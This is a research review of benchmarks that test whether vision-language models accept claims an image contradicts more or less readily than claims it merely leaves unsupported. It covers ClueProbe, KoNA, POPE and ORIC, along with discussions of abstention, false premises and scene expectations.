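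Recent scores on the original labels are therefore hard to interpret. *Atomic Visual Entailment* combined 12 predictions from two openly available models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, by majority vote. Recall on neutral claims was 55 percent, the lowest of the three labels, and the models rarely confused entailment with contradiction. The low neutral recall may partly reflect wrong labels rather than a weakness in handling missing evidence. If 39 percent of the neutral labels are wrong, even a perfect model would agree with only 61 percent of them. A small classifier trained on SNLI-VE's labels raised neutral recall to 68 percent, perhaps partly by learning the errors in those labels.

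In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could judge what follows from a sentence by looking at a picture of it. They took 100 captions from SNLI, had an image generator draw each one, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o to label three sentences against each picture. With one picture per caption, the two models correctly labeled 95 and 98 percent of the contradictions and 90 and 86 percent of the entailments, but only 38 and 39 percent of the neutral sentences.

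Much of this gap comes from the pictures. In one example, the caption describes three men on grass "by the water", and the model must judge whether they are by a lake. The correct label is neutral because the caption doesn't specify the kind of water, but a picture has to show one. If the generator draws a lake, a model that correctly answers "entailment" for the picture is marked wrong. In a second experiment, on a harder set of sentences, GPT-4o labelled 74 percent of the neutral ones correctly when given captions, but only 43 percent when given pictures instead. Its score on contradictions hardly changed. Ignatev and colleagues attribute the drop to pictures that add details missing from the captions, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o accepts claims an image leaves open.

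### What a photograph adds to a black image

The results in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) are more informative because they come from the relabelled test set. The paper tested Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which Meta released in 2024, on 14,740 claims, each paired with the original photograph, a random crop of it or a completely black image.

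They report how often the model chose each label and its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct. The acceptance rates follow from these figures, at least within a range. For each label,

number of correct uses = F1 × (times the model used it + claims it applies to) / 2

With the original photographs, the model answered "entailment" about 8,417 times, while 5,218 claims were entailed. The F1 of 0.657 for this label implies that about 4,479 of those answers were correct, which is 86 percent of the entailed claims. In the other 3,938 or so cases, the model accepted a claim that the image contradicted or did not support. It wrongly answered "contradiction" only about 335 times, which limits how the wrong acceptances can divide between those two groups.

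| What the model received | S | U | C | U − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 86 | 65–73 | 20–26 | 39–53 |
| Photograph, with the labels in another order | 98 | 93–96 | 60–62 | 32–37 |
| Random crop | 62 | 50–56 | 26–30 | 19–30 |
| Black image | 88 | about 82 | about 82 | about 0 |
| Photograph, after training on the task | 87 | 12–19 | 0–5 | 7–19 |

With the black image, the model had only the claims to go on. It accepted more than 80 percent of the claims of every kind, although "neutral" was the right answer nearly every time. When asked to explain its answers, it also made up evidence, describing a person standing at a sink for the claim "the man is inside washing dishes".

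Adding the photograph cut the model's acceptance of contradicted claims by roughly 60 points but its acceptance of unsupported (neutral) claims by only 9 to 17, as asymmetric skepticism predicts. The wording of the claims can't easily explain this difference, because the model accepted both kinds equally often without a photograph. Recall would have hidden the pattern, since it was 27 percent for neutral claims and 19 percent for contradicted ones. The model called more than half of the contradicted claims neutral, so the photograph often stopped it from accepting a claim but didn't lead it to deny the claim.

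The asymmetry also depended on the order of the labels in the prompt. The prompt for the first row listed them as entailment, contradiction, neutral, and the prompt for the second row listed them as contradiction, neutral, entailment. This change alone more than doubled the acceptance of contradicted claims. The model gave the same answer under all six possible orders for fewer than half of the claims. The results for the crops are harder to interpret because the labels describe the full photographs, and cropping may remove the evidence that a label depends on.

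Training on the task greatly reduced the acceptance of unsupported claims, but some asymmetry remained. Pitta and colleagues tested one fairly small model and ran each experiment once. Their results show that the pattern can occur but don't establish how common it is, and stronger current models may behave quite differently.

### A test that reverses the order

The results are different for scientific figures. In *MuSciClaims*, Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) took 505 claims from physics, chemistry and biology papers, each with the figure that supports it. They edited each claim so that the figure contradicted it, and they paired each original claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper to make a neutral example. This gave 1,515 pairs of claims and figures, divided equally among supported, contradicted and neutral. The models also received the figures' captions.

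GPT-4o correctly labelled 46 percent of the neutral claims but only 23 percent of the contradicted ones. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 did better on both, with 79 and 61 percent. Precision and recall again put limits on the acceptance rates. GPT-4o accepted about half of the neutral claims and 70 to 77 percent of the contradicted ones, so its asymmetry was clearly negative. o3 accepted 8 to 21 percent of the neutral claims and 15 to 29 percent of the contradicted ones, and these ranges overlap too much to show which rate was higher. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal had more trouble with neutral claims, labelling only 19 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent of the contradicted ones.

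The way Lal and colleagues made the examples probably explains most of the reversal. A neutral example pairs a claim with a figure about something else. A model can notice the mismatch without reading the figure closely, perhaps from the caption alone. On the biology claims, GPT-4o had an overall F1 score of 0.50 with only the captions and 0.52 with the figures as well. A contradicted example may differ from a true claim by one detail, such as "low concentration" instead of "high concentration". To notice the difference, the model has to find the right panel and read the direction of the effect.

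Lal and colleagues also merged "neutral" and "contradict" into a single "non-support" label. GPT-4o then accepted 70 percent of the unsupported biology claims, up from about 64 percent with three labels. The effect is modest, perhaps because "non-support" is still a correct answer for a neutral claim, whereas a plain "no" may not be.

GPT-4o and o3 are now old models, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer test, with more than 469,000 claims about scientific figures and results for models including GPT-5-mini. But it labels every claim as either supported or refuted, so it can't measure how models handle claims that a figure neither supports nor contradicts.

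*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison. Five people judged each of 225 sentences that SNLI labels as neutral, first against the caption and later against the photograph. The majority label changed for 51 percent of the sentences. Judged against the photographs, about 80 sentences were neutral and about 80 were contradicted. Both groups consist of details that someone added to a caption without contradicting it, so the contradicted sentences are not obviously wrong for the scene.

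The 13 models tested, all openly available and no larger than 27 billion parameters, labelled 42 to 84 percent of the neutral sentences correctly but only 4 to 42 percent of the contradicted ones. Subtle contradictions are evidently hard for these models, but the scores don't show how often the models accepted them. Qwen3-VL-8B got 84 percent of the neutral sentences right, so it accepted at most 16 percent of them. It missed 78 percent of the contradictions, but may have called most of those neutral rather than accepting them. Its asymmetry could therefore be slightly positive or strongly negative.

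People often disagreed about these sentences too. One photograph shows a man with a gun and a dog, and the sentence is "A hunter is posing with his dog". Two people chose neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment. All five agreed on only 92 of the 225 photographs.

### A matched test

An asymmetry is hard to interpret unless the two kinds of claim are equally difficult. A model will look more asymmetric if the contradictions are obvious and the gaps in the evidence are subtle, and less so in the opposite case. Of the tests so far, the black-image comparison comes closest to separating the model's behaviour from the wording of the claims, but it doesn't control for how hard the evidence is to see.

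One solution is to keep the claim the same and change only the photograph. For example, the claim "the kettle was a wedding present" could be paired with three photographs of the kettle with a gift tag on its handle. In the first, the tag reads "Happy wedding day", which supports the claim. In the second, it reads "Happy retirement", which counts strongly against it. In the third, the tag is turned over, which leaves the claim open. The claim's wording, length and prior plausibility are the same in all three cases, so they can't explain a difference in acceptance. A text-only model also can't use the claim to predict the label, because the same sentence appears equally often with each label.

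The evidence also has to be equally easy to use in all three photographs. The lettering should be the same size in the first two, and the tag should be just as visible in the third. Before testing a model, researchers could show the photographs to several people and keep only the sets in which they label all three versions with similar accuracy and speed. That doesn't guarantee the versions are equally hard for a model, which may read small print better than people do and still overlook a blank tag. Varying the tag size would show whether the asymmetry depends on how easy the tags are to read.

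The model should be able to choose any of the three verdicts, presented in random order to average out effects like the one in Llama 3.2. Tests with black images would measure how readily it says yes without evidence. A second version of the test could put the claim in an ordinary request, such as "this kettle was a wedding present, can you write a caption for the photo?" A model may choose "neutral" from a list but still treat the same claim as true in conversation. Scoring this version requires rules for hedged answers and for speakers who may know things the image doesn't show, such as where the kettle came from.

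The results should include S, U and C, along with a count of how often the model gave each label to each kind of claim. The test also needs enough claims to measure the asymmetry precisely. If a model accepts 50 percent of unsupported claims and 30 percent of contradicted ones, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points with 80 independent claims of each kind, and about 7 points with 400.

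## What models do with claims an image cannot confirm

The closest thing to a matched test on recent models is ClueProbe, a benchmark that uses short videos, introduced in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It gives a model suggested answers, some that the video rules out and some that the video leaves open. The model receives a series of frames instead of one image, but the task is otherwise the same as with a photograph.

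### Three levels of evidence in ClueProbe

ClueProbe has 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips, each 3 to 60 seconds long. Half the clips show people doing household activities, and half come from head-mounted cameras worn during everyday tasks. Annotators labelled each question by how much of the answer the clip shows.

- Answerable (661 questions): the clip settles the question, such as which tool someone is using to tighten wheel nuts.
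- Guessable (429): the answer is out of sight, but a visible clue narrows it to a few candidates. In one clip only the neck of an instrument is in the frame, with strings under the player's fingers, so it could be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.
- Unanswerable (631): nothing in the clip bears on the answer. A head-mounted camera never shows the colour of its wearer's hair, for example.

A model should give a definite answer at the first level, make a hedged guess at the second, and abstain at the third. Ten models answered every question under two prompts. The plain prompt asks for a brief, direct answer based only on the video. The three-way prompt also allows a hedged guess or a statement that the video doesn't show the answer.

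Zhang and colleagues then took 300 of the questions (200 answerable and 100 unanswerable) and changed one thing at a time. They added a suggested answer, presupposed an event that never happens in the clip, or replaced the clip with ten seconds of black video or with unrelated footage.

### Suggested answers that are wrong or merely unsupported

Suppose a clip shows someone playing a guitar, and the question is "What type of instrument is the wearer playing? Is it an accordion?" The clip contradicts the suggestion. For the unanswerable questions, the suggestion is a plausible answer that the clip neither supports nor contradicts. The wording varies and is sometimes leading ("It should be X, right?"). The table gives the percentage of contradicted suggestions (C) and unsupported suggestions (U) that each of the five tested models accepted.

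| Model | C, plain | U, plain | U − C | C, three-way | U, three-way | U − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 2.0 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.5 | 19.0 | 13.5 | 30.5 | 30.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 31.0 | 73.0 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 58.0 | 18.5 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 29.6 | 70.7 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 22.0 | −16.5 |

Under the plain prompt, every model accepted unsupported suggestions more often than contradicted ones. The difference is very large for the two weakest models. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the difference is smaller than its margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. All five models accepted at least 94 percent of correct suggestions, so none was rejecting everything.

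Three of the models also answered without any video, which shows how readily they accept the suggestions from the wording alone.

| Model (plain prompt) | C without video | C with video | U without video | U with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.5 | 5.5 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.5 | 31.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 59.0 | 29.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 |

Without the video, each model accepted suggestions that the video contradicted about as often as suggestions it did not support. Adding the video cut acceptance of the contradicted suggestions by 29 to 47 points, but acceptance of the unsupported ones fell by at most 12 points and in one case rose. Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern when Pitta and colleagues replaced photographs with black images. In both tests, the models used what they could see to reject claims, but seeing no evidence for a claim did little to make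 them reject it.

The contradictions were not unusually easy. Most of the wrong suggestions were answers that some model had given, and half of the answerable questions were ones that most models got wrong in a trial run. But the contradicted and unsupported suggestions belong to different questions, so they may still differ in difficulty.

Qwen3-VL-8B's low acceptance rate makes it look more careful than it is. Under the plain prompt, it accepted only 19 percent of the unsupported suggestions, but it never abstained. It must have denied the other 81 percent or given some other answer, and the video supports neither. GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on 66 percent of the suggestions.

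With the three-way prompt, VideoLLaMA3-7B began to abstain, and its acceptance of unsupported suggestions fell from 71 to 22 percent. But it accepted more contradicted suggestions, and its asymmetry reversed. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted more of both kinds under the same prompt, and its asymmetry disappeared because it became much worse at rejecting contradicted suggestions.

### Events that never happened

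Besides suggesting false answers for the model to judge, Zhang and colleagues hid false claims in the background of a question. One version of the guitar question asks which instrument the person keeps playing after a lamp by the sofa goes out, but the lamp stays on throughout the clip. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra treated such events as real in 47 percent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 41 percent. Both models accepted only 1 or 2 percent of the suggested answers that the video contradicted.

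A presupposition is therefore much harder for these models to reject than a suggestion, even though the video is evidence against both. The three-way prompt reduced Gemini's rate to 13 percent but left GPT's at 46 percent. It raised Qwen3-VL-2B's rate from 38 to 71 percent.

Some of these acceptances are less serious than they look. A model can accept the false premise that the lamp went out and still correctly answer that the instrument is a guitar, much as a listener who hears "Fred's children" accepts that Fred has children. The model may also have weaker evidence against a false premise than a person watching the clip would. GPT-6.1 Terra received one frame per second, up to 32 frames, and some of the false premises describe actions by the main person. A brief action could fall between two frames, so its absence from the frames is weaker evidence that it didn't happen. This applies less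 to the lamp, which would probably have stayed dark for several frames if it had gone out.

### Noticing that the answer is missing

Most questions in ClueProbe contain no suggestion, so the model has to detect unprompted that the clip doesn't show the answer. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on 47.9 percent of the unanswerable questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 39.4 percent, and the eight open models on 3 to 27 percent. With the three-way prompt, the rates rose to 78.0 percent for GPT, 86.2 percent for Gemini, and between 33 and 88 percent for the open models. Much of the failure under the plain prompt therefore comes from not treating abstention as an option.

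Suggesting an answer can make abstention more or less frequent, depending on the model. On the 100 unanswerable questions in the smaller test, GPT abstained 40 percent of the time with the original wording and 66 percent when the question included a plausible answer. Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 12 percent to none. GPT, at least, seems to abstain more readily when given a claim to check than when asked an open question, which it answers by making up a claim of its own.

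The three-way prompt also made models abstain when they had useful clues. VideoLLaMA3-7B abstained on 60 percent of the guessable questions and Gemini on 35 percent. Only GPT gave a suitable hedged guess on about half of them. Under the plain prompt, no model gave a suitable hedged guess on more than 3.3 percent of these questions, and the models gave definite answers to nearly all the rest. The models reached an answer that fitted the clue 77 percent of the time on average, but they stated it as fact, so a person reading "a guitar" could not tell that the model had seen only strings and a neck.

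Models abstain more often when a video is entirely black than when it only lacks the detail a question asks about. Under the plain prompt, GPT abstained on 73 percent of questions paired with a black clip, but on only 40 percent of the ordinary unanswerable questions in the same test. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering abstained on 89 percent of the black clips and 27 percent of the unanswerable questions in the full benchmark. A test that only blacks out images will therefore overestimate how well a model detects missing details in normal ones. When GPT received no video at all, however, it abstained on only 5 percent of the unanswerable questions.

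How often a model abstains also depends on why the answer isn't visible. With the three-way prompt, InternVL3.5-8B abstained on 56 percent of questions about things too small or blurred to make out, 25 percent of those about things hidden or out of frame, and 14 percent of those about events before or after the clip. Seven of the eight open models abstained least on this last kind of question, perhaps because nothing in the frames shows that something is missing. GPT and Gemini instead abstained least on questions about small or blurred details.

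Models are especially likely to give an unsupported answer when asked why something happened. One clip shows a woman standing by a stove with her arms crossed, and nothing in it explains why. Under the plain prompt, eight of the ten models offered an explanation, such as that she was waiting for food or supervising the person with the camera.

### Training a model to make hedged guesses

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could fix this. They wrote 546 training questions about other videos and trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on them. Both copies learned to answer the answerable questions and abstain on the unanswerable ones. They differed only on the 147 guessable questions. One learned to abstain on these too, and the other learned to reply "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue.

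| Three-way prompt, percent | Before training | Trained to abstain | Trained to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable guesses on guessable questions | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40.4 |
| Abstains on guessable questions | 51.3 | 91.6 | 30.8 |
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 86.8 | 99.2 | 87.3 |
| Abstains on answerable questions | 2.7 | 15.7 | 2.1 |

Training the model to abstain at every gap made it withhold answers it could have given, including some that the video plainly showed. Training on guesses avoided this, although the model now hedged on 7 percent of the answerable questions. The new behavior carried over to the head-mounted clips, none of which were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained only the language part of the model and left its vision encoder unchanged, so the improvement came from using the encoder's existing output differently.

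A third copy was trained on both prompts. Under the plain prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, it abstained on 89 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 11 percent before training. Under the three-way prompt, however, it abstained on only 64 percent of black clips, down from almost all of them before.

Training also made the models accept more unsupported suggestions, if hedged answers such as "probably X" count as acceptance. With the three-way prompt, the original model accepted 28 percent of them, the copy trained to guess accepted 39 percent, and the copy trained on both prompts accepted 46 percent. But the share stated as fact fell from 23 percent in the original model to 5 and 7 percent in the two copies, respectively, because most acceptances had become hedged guesses. Training therefore appears to have made the asymmetry worse if those guesses count, and to have nearly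 removed it if only flat statements do. Neither count is quite right, because the hedged guesses are more honest than flat statements but still treat the user's suggestion as evidence of what the video shows.

### False premises and unknowable details in photographs

Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, compared similar cases in photographs. Their benchmark, KoNA, has five kinds of request that a model should not simply go along with, three of which matter here. A false premise misstates one clearly visible detail, such as the number of elephants. A visually inaccessible detail is hidden, blurred or otherwise impossible to make out. An unknowable detail is something a photograph can't establish, such as people's relationships or intentions. The model should correct the false premise, and in the other two cases it should say that the image doesn't show the answer.

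Each problem appears once on its own and once in a compound question that also has an answerable part. The table gives the percentage of suitable responses to single questions, then to compound questions. A suitable response to a compound question must also address the answerable part.

| Model | False premise | Visually inaccessible | Unknowable |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 40 / 10 | 27 / 22 | 18 / 12 |
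| InternVL3-78B | 35 / 12 | 42 / 40 | 39 / 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35 / 9 | 32 / 27 | 19 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88 / 40 | 80 / 50 | 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5 | 63 / 14 | 58 / 48 | 34 / 34 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78 / 38 | 47 / 39 | 39 / 36 |

On single questions, every model except InternVL3-78B handled false premises better than either kind of missing evidence. For those five models, the gap between false premises and unknowable details was 16 to 39 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 8 points. The gap between false premises and inaccessible details was much less consistent, and for GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B it could be due to chance. These models seem better at recognizing that print is too blurred to read than at recognizing that a photograph can't show who is married to whom.

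This pattern fits asymmetric skepticism, but KoNA doesn't measure that directly. It records whether the model responded correctly, and a model can fail on an unknowable detail by denying it as well as by accepting it.

The order reverses with compound questions. Five models handled false premises worst, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did about equally well on all three kinds. The examples suggest that this is because combining questions turns the contradicted claim into a presupposition, while the model still has to supply a missing detail. A single question about a false premise asks about the false detail directly, as in "Are there four elephants visible in the enclosure?" The compound version takes the number for granted and asks what is lying on the ground in front of "the four elephants". A compound question about an unreadable label still asks directly for the brand name, along with the shape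 of the jar.

Instructions on when to correct, abstain or refuse raised GPT-5's score on compound questions from 48 to 66 percent for inaccessible details and from 34 to 55 percent for unknowable ones, but only from 14 to 18 percent for false premises. This fits the explanation above, since telling a model that it may object would help little if it never examines the premise. Training InternVL3-2B on examples from KoNA raised the share of compound false premises it handled correctly from 10 to 82 percent, but lowered its score on fully answerable questions from 77 to 70 percent.

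### Instructions that mention absent objects

An instruction can also presuppose something false. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 142 instructions that mention an object missing from the image, such as a request to take a frying pan off the front burner and wash it when there is no pan on the stove. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem 28 percent of the time, GPT-4o 44 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 63 percent. When asked directly whether the object was present, these three models answered correctly 96, 90 and 96 percent of the time, respectively. An earlier preprint with the same title reports the same study on six of the nine models, so it is not separate evidence.

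A model could score high on the direct question by always answering "no", because every object in this group was absent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have done this, since it also scored 96 percent here but only 3 percent on questions about contradictory web pages, where the right answer was always "yes". Always answering "no" can't explain o3's result, because o3 scored 75 percent on the web pages and 98 percent on a third set where "yes" was also correct.

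The main difficulty for o3, then, was questioning the instruction's premise rather than noticing that the pan was missing. It usually just carried out the instruction. A system message telling it to be cautious and to question the user's request raised its score on absent objects by 23 points.

In this test, the image contradicts a claim if it shows the place where the object should be, such as an empty front burner. If the object could be outside the frame, its absence is weaker evidence, and the claim may only be unsupported. Yan and colleagues don't separate these cases, and they have no comparison group of instructions with unsupported premises. Their results show how much the form of a claim matters, but not whether models are more skeptical of contradicted claims than of unsupported ones.

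### Tests that measure only abstention

Other studies measure how often models abstain when evidence is missing, but do not test contradicted claims. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed one piece of furniture in front of another in simulated rooms. When less than 5 percent of an object remained visible, the correct answer to questions about its position, distance or size was "Cannot determine". GPT-5-mini chose this answer 8 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 21 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 51 percent and GPT-4o 64 percent.

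GPT-4o's higher rate doesn't mean it was better at recognizing hidden objects. No model exceeded 55 percent on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were warranted) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained).

| Model | Precision | Recall | Abstains on answerable questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 64 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 51 | 9 |
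| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 8 | 1 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the share of questions that were unanswerable, which was 22 percent. GPT-4o abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered, so a general tendency to abstain accounts for much of its high recall. In a sample of unanswerable questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "Cannot determine" on 56 percent when it was given the image and 49 percent when it was given only the text, which suggests that the image had only a small effect on abstention.

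In this study, the models chose among several answers rather than judging a claim. Answering a question about a hidden chair is a related mistake, because the answer includes something the image doesn't show, but the study has no contradicted claims to compare it with.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It uses 1,500 questions about invented or impossible things, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. When given four suggested answers, all wrong, GPT-4o abstained on 48 to 74 percent of the questions, depending on the kind of image, and GPT-4.1 on 14 to 34 percent. Without the suggestions, the rates rose to 69 to 93 percent for GPT-4o and 50 to 81 percent for GPT-4.1.

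A list of plausible answers may draw models into accepting one, but the prompt's instructions could also explain the results. Both versions required the model to reply with an option number and to use 5 if the answer was uncertain, so 5 was the only number left once the suggestions were removed. LLaVA, an older open model, abstained on at least 95 percent of the questions in the version without suggestions, but also on 97 percent of ordinary questions that it should have answered.

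### Contradictions that run against expectations

Models can also miss contradictions that are clearly visible. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and asked five models to count the legs, stripes or rows. The models were always right on the original pictures. On the altered ones they were right 17 percent of the time on average, and only 2 percent of the time for animal legs. About 76 percent of all their answers matched what someone would expect without looking closely, such as four legs for a dog.

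The questions were neutral, so the false claim came from the models' own expectations. The models also did badly when the question contained the claim, as in "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, perhaps because the familiar setting had helped prompt the usual answer.

Bayes' rule shows why a strong expectation can override a correct observation. Suppose that one in a million dog photographs shows a dog with five legs, and that a model miscounts four legs as five once in every thousand photographs. When the model counts five, the probability that the dog really has five legs is still only about 0.001. Assuming a miscount would be sensible for everyday photographs, but it fails nearly every time in a test full of altered pictures. It would also mislead a person who asked for a count because something looked odd. Looking again more carefully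 can help a model avoid this problem by making a miscount less likely. On some of the questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 percent, but accuracy fell again beyond a certain length.

All five models date from early 2025, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of current models. But newer models still miss contradictions of another kind, where the expectation comes from the wording of the question rather than from general knowledge. In ClueProbe, GPT-6.1 Terra missed the contradiction for nearly half of the events that never happened.

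### Which comparisons show the asymmetry

| Comparison | Does it show asymmetric skepticism? |
|---|---|
| ClueProbe, suggested answers, plain prompt | Yes for four of five models; uncertain for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| ClueProbe, suggested answers, three-way prompt | Clearly for Qwen3-VL-2B, barely for Gemini 3.8 Flash; reversed for VideoLLaMA3-7B |
| KoNA, single questions | Consistent with it for five of six models, mainly on unknowable details |
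| KoNA, compound questions | No; five of six models do worst on false premises |
| Absent objects, spatial questions, *VisionTrap*, altered images | Cannot tell, because each lacks one half of the comparison |

The positive results come from questions that ask the model to judge the claim itself. When the contradicted claim is instead built into the question as an assumption, the advantage shrinks or reverses. The same happened in MuSciClaims, where the contradictions were small changes to true statements about scientific figures. Models reject a claim that an image contradicts only if they compare the claim with the image, and the question's wording strongly affects whether they do.

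None of these studies fairly compares unsupported presuppositions, such as the sleeping cat's collar, with contradicted ones of the same form. ClueProbe's presupposed events are all false, and KoNA's compound questions often ask directly for the missing detail. So far, the asymmetry is best established for claims that a model has been asked to check, under prompts that don't mention abstaining. It is much larger in small open models than in the strongest models.

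## Plausible positions and expected objects

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen sink under a window, with a garden and a telephone wire outside. One person says "there is a bird on the wire" and another says "there is a bird in the sink". The photograph and the object are the same, but the first claim sounds far more likely. Three separate things can make such a claim right or wrong:

- Scene fit: whether the object belongs in a scene like this. A bird suits a view of a garden, and a giraffe does not.
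- Positional plausibility: whether the stated place suits the object. Birds often sit on wires and rarely in sinks.
- Local evidence: whether anything visible at the stated place could be the object. A dark speck on the wire might be a bird, but a bare stretch of wire can't be.

A viewer can judge whether an object fits the scene from a glance at the whole photograph, and whether its position is plausible largely from the sentence. Checking the local evidence is the only step that requires looking at the wire.

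Research on human vision similarly distinguishes semantic regularities (what belongs in a scene) from syntactic ones (where things are placed). *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) tests VLMs on the semantic kind, for example by replacing the laptop in an office photograph with something that doesn't belong there. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, measure how well an object fits a scene partly by frequency, such as the share of kitchens that contain it. They also separate large "anchor" objects, such as a stove, from the smaller objects whose presence and position an anchor predicts, such as a pan. When they greyed out everything except one object, two models picked the right scene from eight options 59 and 53 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent by chance. One recognised object can therefore be enough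 to suggest a whole scene, and presumably the other objects usually found there.

A preference for plausible places isn't always an error. Suppose that one photograph in 20 like this one has a bird on the wire and one in 10,000 has a bird in the sink. Suppose also that a dark speck is 18 times more likely to appear at the stated place if a bird is there, and that a viewer would overlook a bird at a clearly visible place only once in 100 times. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

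| Stated place | Before looking | Dark speck there | Clearly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the wire | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.0005 |
| In the sink | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.000001 |

A careful viewer would be much more willing to believe that a speck is a bird if it is on a wire than if it is in a sink. But if the wire is clearly empty, the claim "there is a bird on the wire" is almost certainly false, however often birds sit there. A model that accepts the claim because it is plausible is relying on its expectations over what the photograph shows.

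### Polling for absent objects

Most of the evidence concerns scene fit. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced a test called POPE, short for "polling-based object probing evaluation". It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection, with three present and three absent objects for each photograph. The test selects the absent objects in one of three ways:

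- at random;
- by frequency, taking the objects that appear most often in the whole collection;
- by co-occurrence, taking the objects that most often appear alongside things in this photograph.

For a photograph of a dining table, co-occurrence might select a fork or a cup. Because half the questions concern absent objects, the published figures show how often a model accepted one:

false acceptances = 2 × (share of all answers that were "yes") − (share of present objects accepted)

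| Model | Random, % | Frequent, % | Co-occurring, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16 | 31 | 45 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27 | 46 | 50 |
| LLaVA | 91 | 95 | 98 |

LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, so its results are weak evidence of how expectations affect its answers. InstructBLIP accepted co-occurring objects almost three times as often as random ones.

The models' own descriptions suggest a reason. On average, about half of the absent objects that four models mentioned were among the ten most common of MSCOCO's 80 object types. In photographs with a dining table, more than half of the absent objects were among the ten types that most often appear with one. Li and colleagues think the models learned these associations from training examples built largely on MSCOCO. The words a model has already written may add to the effect. In *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models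 based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, Datta and Sundararaman (2025) looked at the objects that LLaVA and another early model, mPLUG-Owl, invented in descriptions. For 20 percent of LLaVA's invented objects and 16 percent of mPLUG-Owl's, the object was the type that most often appears with something the description had already mentioned.

The labels may explain part of the difference. A dining table is more likely to have a fork than a surfboard that the annotators missed or that is hidden behind a bowl. POPE counts "no" as the right answer in both cases, so its claims about objects it treats as absent probably include some that are only unsupported and a few that are true. The source of the labels also matters, since InstructBLIP's false acceptances of co-occurring objects rose from 45 to 71 percent when software instead of people labelled the objects.

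### Expected objects in newer models

These scores are now out of date, and a later test of the same kind, *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), found much lower rates of false acceptance. It has 1,000 questions about absent objects that suit the scene and 1,000 about present objects that don't. It chooses the absent objects by finding a similar photograph and having CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, rank the candidates against it. It chooses the present objects by giving GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in the photograph, without the photograph itself, and keeping the smaller objects that GPT-5 judges unlikely to appear there.

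| Model | Accepts an expected but absent object, % | Misses an unexpected but present object, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 | 25 |
| InternVL3-9B | 18 | 28 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 31 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 32 | 19 |

The three best models made more errors by denying objects that were present than by accepting objects that were absent. GPT-5 failed to recognise a prominent toy-like train in an office scene. Expectations apparently lead models both to accept an absent ball on a baseball field and to overlook a train in an office. But GPT-5's score on present objects may be unfairly low, because the test consists of objects that GPT-5 itself judged unlikely.

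In a smaller experiment, *ORIC* kept the photographs fixed and changed only the object in the question. For a field with a cow, "Is there a truck in the image?" became "Is there a sheep in the image?" The F1 scores of four models fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60, not far above chance. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 questions of each kind. A sheep also suits a rural scene better than a truck does and looks more like the cow, so either difference could have contributed to the drop.

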